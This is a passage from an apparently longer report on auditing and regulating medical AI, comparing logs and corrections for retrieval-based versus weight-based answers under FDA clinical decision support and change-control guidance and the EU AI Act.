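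The result is therefore an estimate, and only retraining without the example can confirm it. ChatDoctor's developers could do that in three hours for one dialogue, but for a document in the base model's training text they would have to retrain LLaMA from scratch.

### What an audit log should contain

A log can't prove which source a model used, but it can store what reviewers need for these tests. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two reviewers judged the citations in 96 answers separately from whether the answers were right. They could open each cited document with the passage highlighted, and a separate list showed the documents that the system had retrieved but not cited. They could not have done this review with a log that stored only the final answer and its links.

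| Field | Knowledge from a database | Knowledge from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Instructions, conversation and retrieved text, exactly as the model received them | Instructions and conversation |
| Model | Version and checksum of the weights | The same, plus the base model and every later training run or edit |
| Settings | Randomness setting and random seed | The same |
| Search | Query, software version and state of the collection | None |
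| Evidence | Key, full text, rank and validity dates of each retrieved passage | Name, version, checksum and known dates of each training file |
| Answer | Original output, with the passage cited for each statement | Original output, with any references marked as unretrieved |
| Support | Verdict for each statement, with the checker's name | The same, using a source that the reviewer finds afterwards |
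| Cause | Results of reruns with a changed or missing passage | Text matches and influence estimates, marked as unconfirmed |
| Correction | Old and new record, editor, date and reason | Examples added or removed, old and new weights, and test results |

The biggest difference is in the evidence field, which for a database contains the few passages retrieved for a particular answer. When answers come from the model's weights, the field contains the same list of training files for every answer until the next training run, so a reviewer can't use it to explain why one answer was wrong and another right.

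The search field should also record when a search returns nothing, because the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* treats any answer without retrieved evidence as unsupported. The report also warns checkers not to invent missing reasoning. For the same reason, an explanation that the model writes afterwards shouldn't go into the log as evidence of how it reached the answer.

Some tests also need the original model. The records published with *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* include prompts, settings, original outputs and checksums, so outsiders can audit what GPT-5.5 produced. To repeat those runs exactly, they need access to OpenAI's Codex service, but anyone with suitable hardware can rerun the open models from the recorded versions. A hospital that rents its model should therefore test, while that version is still available, whether its answers reflect changes to the records.

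## Rules on changing and reviewing medical AI

Hospitals and developers can decide what to log and how to correct an answer, within the law. In the United States, the rules depend largely on whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regards the software as a medical device. If it does, the maker needs the agency's authorisation to sell the software and may need it again to change it. FDA guidance isn't binding, and makers can meet the law in other ways, but it is the best available indication of what the agency will accept.

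### When US law exempts the software

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software for health professionals from the definition of a device. The current explanation of this exemption is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January. The software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records, guidelines or drug labels.
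3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Software that advises patients fails the third condition, and FDA states that it meets the definition of a device. One example is a program that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes. The guidance doesn't mention ChatDoctor, HuatuoGPT, BianQue or RagPULSE, but by the same reasoning they would probably count as devices if a company offered them to American patients, however well they cited their sources. Under other policies, FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules for some patient software. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the revision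 still covers only tools for professionals.

The hospital system that answers doctors' questions about meltrapine has a better chance of exemption. FDA's examples of potentially exempt software include a program that recommends how to use a drug, in line with its current approved label. In a footnote, FDA adds that makers should keep such information up to date, display its source prominently and give users access to current information, for example through a link to a trusted database of drug labels. Once the dose on the label changes to 20 mg, a system that still answers 40 mg no longer fits this example, whether the old dose comes from its weights or from an outdated leaflet left in its database.

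A language model often gives a single answer, which can also be a problem because FDA considers a specific treatment directive to fail the third condition. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules.

### What a doctor must be able to review

Two of FDA's examples, a cancer program and a depression program, differ mainly in what they show the doctor. Both rank approved treatments by their results in a database of clinical studies, using the patient's diagnosis and demographics. The cancer program can be exempt because it identifies the full study reports, summarises how strong each study is and points out those that best match the patient. The depression program is a device because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the closest studies.

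In a third example, an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases suggests what to do after a mammogram. It resembles a system with its knowledge in the weights. The FDA treats it as a device because doctors can't tell which details of the record it considers, whether the development and test data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

FDA does not compare retrieval with training. Applying its recommendations to each gives roughly this picture:

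| What FDA recommends showing | Answer from a medicine database | Answer from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sources, with a date or version where relevant | The drug record and its dates | A description of the training data |
| How the developer built and tested the software | Tests of the model and the search | Tests of the model |
| How the information applies to this patient | The record's conditions beside the patient's details | An explanation written by the model, which may not reflect how it reached the answer |
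| What is unknown | Missing patient details, and searches that found nothing | Missing patient details |

The guidance doesn't rule out a model that answers from its weights. It lists AI among the methods that a maker can describe in plain language, along with the data and the results of clinical studies. Such a description would help a doctor judge the model's general reliability more than the basis for a particular dose. The mammogram example suggests that FDA would want more, though a maker could argue that the description is enough.

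A citation may not be enough for a retrieval system either, since the model may have written the dose from what it learned in training rather than from the cited source. FDA doesn't discuss this case. It does advise makers to avoid information overload and put the most relevant information first, which would be a reason not to show a doctor 33 equally prominent citations.

Software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth condition because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review anything. FDA also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure. The same system might therefore be exempt if sold for routine prescriptions but would not be if sold for emergencies. Covington notes that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

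### Getting changes approved in advance

A device maker generally has to apply to FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. However, FDA can review a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and the maker can then carry out the planned changes without applying again.

The guidance in force is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. It calls for the same three parts as FDA's December 2024 version, which explains them in detail:

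- **Description of the changes.** The maker lists a limited number of specific changes that it can test, says how often it expects to make them, and states whether software or people will carry them out.
- **Protocol.** The maker sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update.
- **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all of them together.

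The protocol has to set the pass mark before testing begins. Developers must keep the test data away from the people and programs that train the model, and compare the changed device with both the original and the previous version. Comparing it only with the previous version would let small losses add up. If each update could score one point below the last, the device could be ten points worse after ten updates without failing a test.

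If the device fails and the maker can't fix the problem, the maker must record the failure and leave out the change. The plan should also cover how the maker will inform users, monitor the device after release and, where appropriate, restore an earlier version.

Whether a later change needs a new submission depends on how it relates to the plan:

| Change | What the maker has to do |
|---|---|
| In the plan and made according to the protocol | Document it; no new submission |
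| In the plan, but made in another way | Probably submit again |
| Outside the plan | Submit if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or makes a major change to the intended use |
| A change to the plan itself | Generally submit again |

In one of the FDA's examples, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin. A retrained version that meets these limits needs no new submission. Another version turns out to predict instability before it begins. To advertise this ability, the maker has to make a new submission, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

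### Retraining the weights on new dialogues

A plan can cover retraining on new data. FDA lists better performance from retraining among the suitable changes, as long as the data come from the same intended patients and the same type of input. This suggests that a plan for a model that advises adults could cover retraining on new conversations with adults. It probably would not cover adding children's conversations in order to offer the model to parents, unless the plan provided for that.

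The FDA also asks how newer data will supplement or replace older data so that the model reflects the current standard of care, and how the maker will remove obsolete data. If clinicians' judgments determine the right answers, the agency asks how many clinicians took part and what their qualifications were. ChatDoctor's developers would struggle to answer these questions because their dialogues are undated and anonymous.

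The plan should also specify the size of the test. Suppose it requires evidence that a retrained model gives a wrong maximum dose less than 1% of the time. A model with an error rate of exactly 1% would answer 50 independent questions without a mistake about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), so a perfect score on 50 questions is weak evidence. The same model would answer 300 questions without a mistake only about 5% of the time, which makes a perfect score on a test of that size reasonable evidence.

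Updating the model every week would make testing expensive. The FDA asks how makers will prevent developers from learning too much about a test set they use repeatedly. Using 300 new questions for every update would avoid this problem, but would mean writing 15,600 questions a year. The maker would also have to test the model's other knowledge and skills, since retraining can damage them.

The guidance gives little help with judging free text. Its six worked examples cover patient monitoring, skin lesions, ventilator settings, taking images, feeding tubes and an optical imaging system. A maker can test an alarm by counting missed emergencies and false alarms, but a conversation may have several acceptable replies. FDA doesn't say how to score a reply that gives the right dose but leaves out a contraindication.

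### Replacing a record in the database

FDA's guidance is much less clear about correcting a drug record in a database that the model searches, which does not change the model's weights. Its main categories of suitable change are improvements in measured performance, changes to inputs, and certain changes to how or for whom a device is used. None of these plainly covers a corrected dose. A retrieved record is technically an input to the model, but FDA's examples of inputs are things like scans and a patient's age.

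The general rule still applies, so the maker has to decide whether the new record could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. One could argue that copying a new dose from an approved label only keeps the device working as authorised, or that changing a maximum dose obviously affects safety. I think the first reading is more sensible for routine corrections, because requiring a submission for each would leave known errors in use for longer. But FDA hasn't endorsed that reading, and replacing the whole collection or the search method would be much harder to describe as routine.

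A careful maker could put record updates into the plan and ask FDA about them beforehand. FDA's webinar transcript *Final Guidance* (2025) explains that the law on these plans covers all kinds of devices. The maker therefore wouldn't first have to show that a database edit changes the AI. The plan could name the permitted sources, require a pharmacist's approval, and specify tests for the new dose and for drugs with similar names.

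Testing should also be easier after a database edit than after retraining. The maker can run a large set of questions through the search before and after the edit and compare the retrieved passages. If the model, its settings and all the text it receives are the same, the edit can't have changed the answer, so only questions with different passages need another medical check. After retraining, the maker can't exclude any questions this way, because new weights can change any answer.

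Even when a change needs no submission, device makers have to document it in their quality system, the procedures and records that the law requires them to maintain. A sensible minimum for an update to a database record would be the old and new text, the reason for the change and the test results.

### FDA's questions about generative AI

Nobody has yet tested these arguments on a regulated product that generates its answers. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way. On 18 August, FDA (2026) had published a discussion paper saying that generative AI devices may carry risks that older medical software does not.

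The paper contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). One idea is to assess a device's competence first with benchmarks and then in clinical use, an approach loosely modelled on physician training. According to the law firm Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026), makers may also have to monitor the base model, also called the foundation model. This matters for both routes. If a supplier replaces the model that answers from a medicine database, the answers can change even though the records stay the same.

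The questions also cover master files for foundation models. In other areas, a supplier can use a master file to give FDA confidential information that a device maker can cite without seeing. Such a file might let FDA examine a base model's training data, which ChatDoctor's developers could not have supplied for LLaMA. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and commenters disagreed about how to regulate these devices.

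### Logs and modifications in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. This includes much of the software that informs diagnosis or treatment. As adopted, the Act applies its high-risk duties to these devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this until August 2028 at the latest. As of December 2026, makers do not yet have to meet these duties under either timetable, but they must already follow the EU's separate medical device rules.

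High-risk systems will have to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system in use. Providers and the organisations that use the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, so it doesn't expressly require a medical system to log the retrieved passage, although reviewers need that passage to trace a wrong dose.

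Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. It has to describe where the training data came from and how the developers selected and cleaned them. This could preserve a record of a dialogue collection long after the logs have been deleted, but it wouldn't link an answer to a particular dialogue. A hospital that wants to investigate a wrong dose a year later would need to keep its logs for longer than the six-month minimum.

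A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act defines it as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Unplanned retraining on new dialogues could qualify if, for example, it made the model less accurate. A routine correction to a dose in a database seems less likely to qualify, especially if the provider described the updating procedure from the start. Both conclusions are inferences, because the definition doesn't mention weights or databases.
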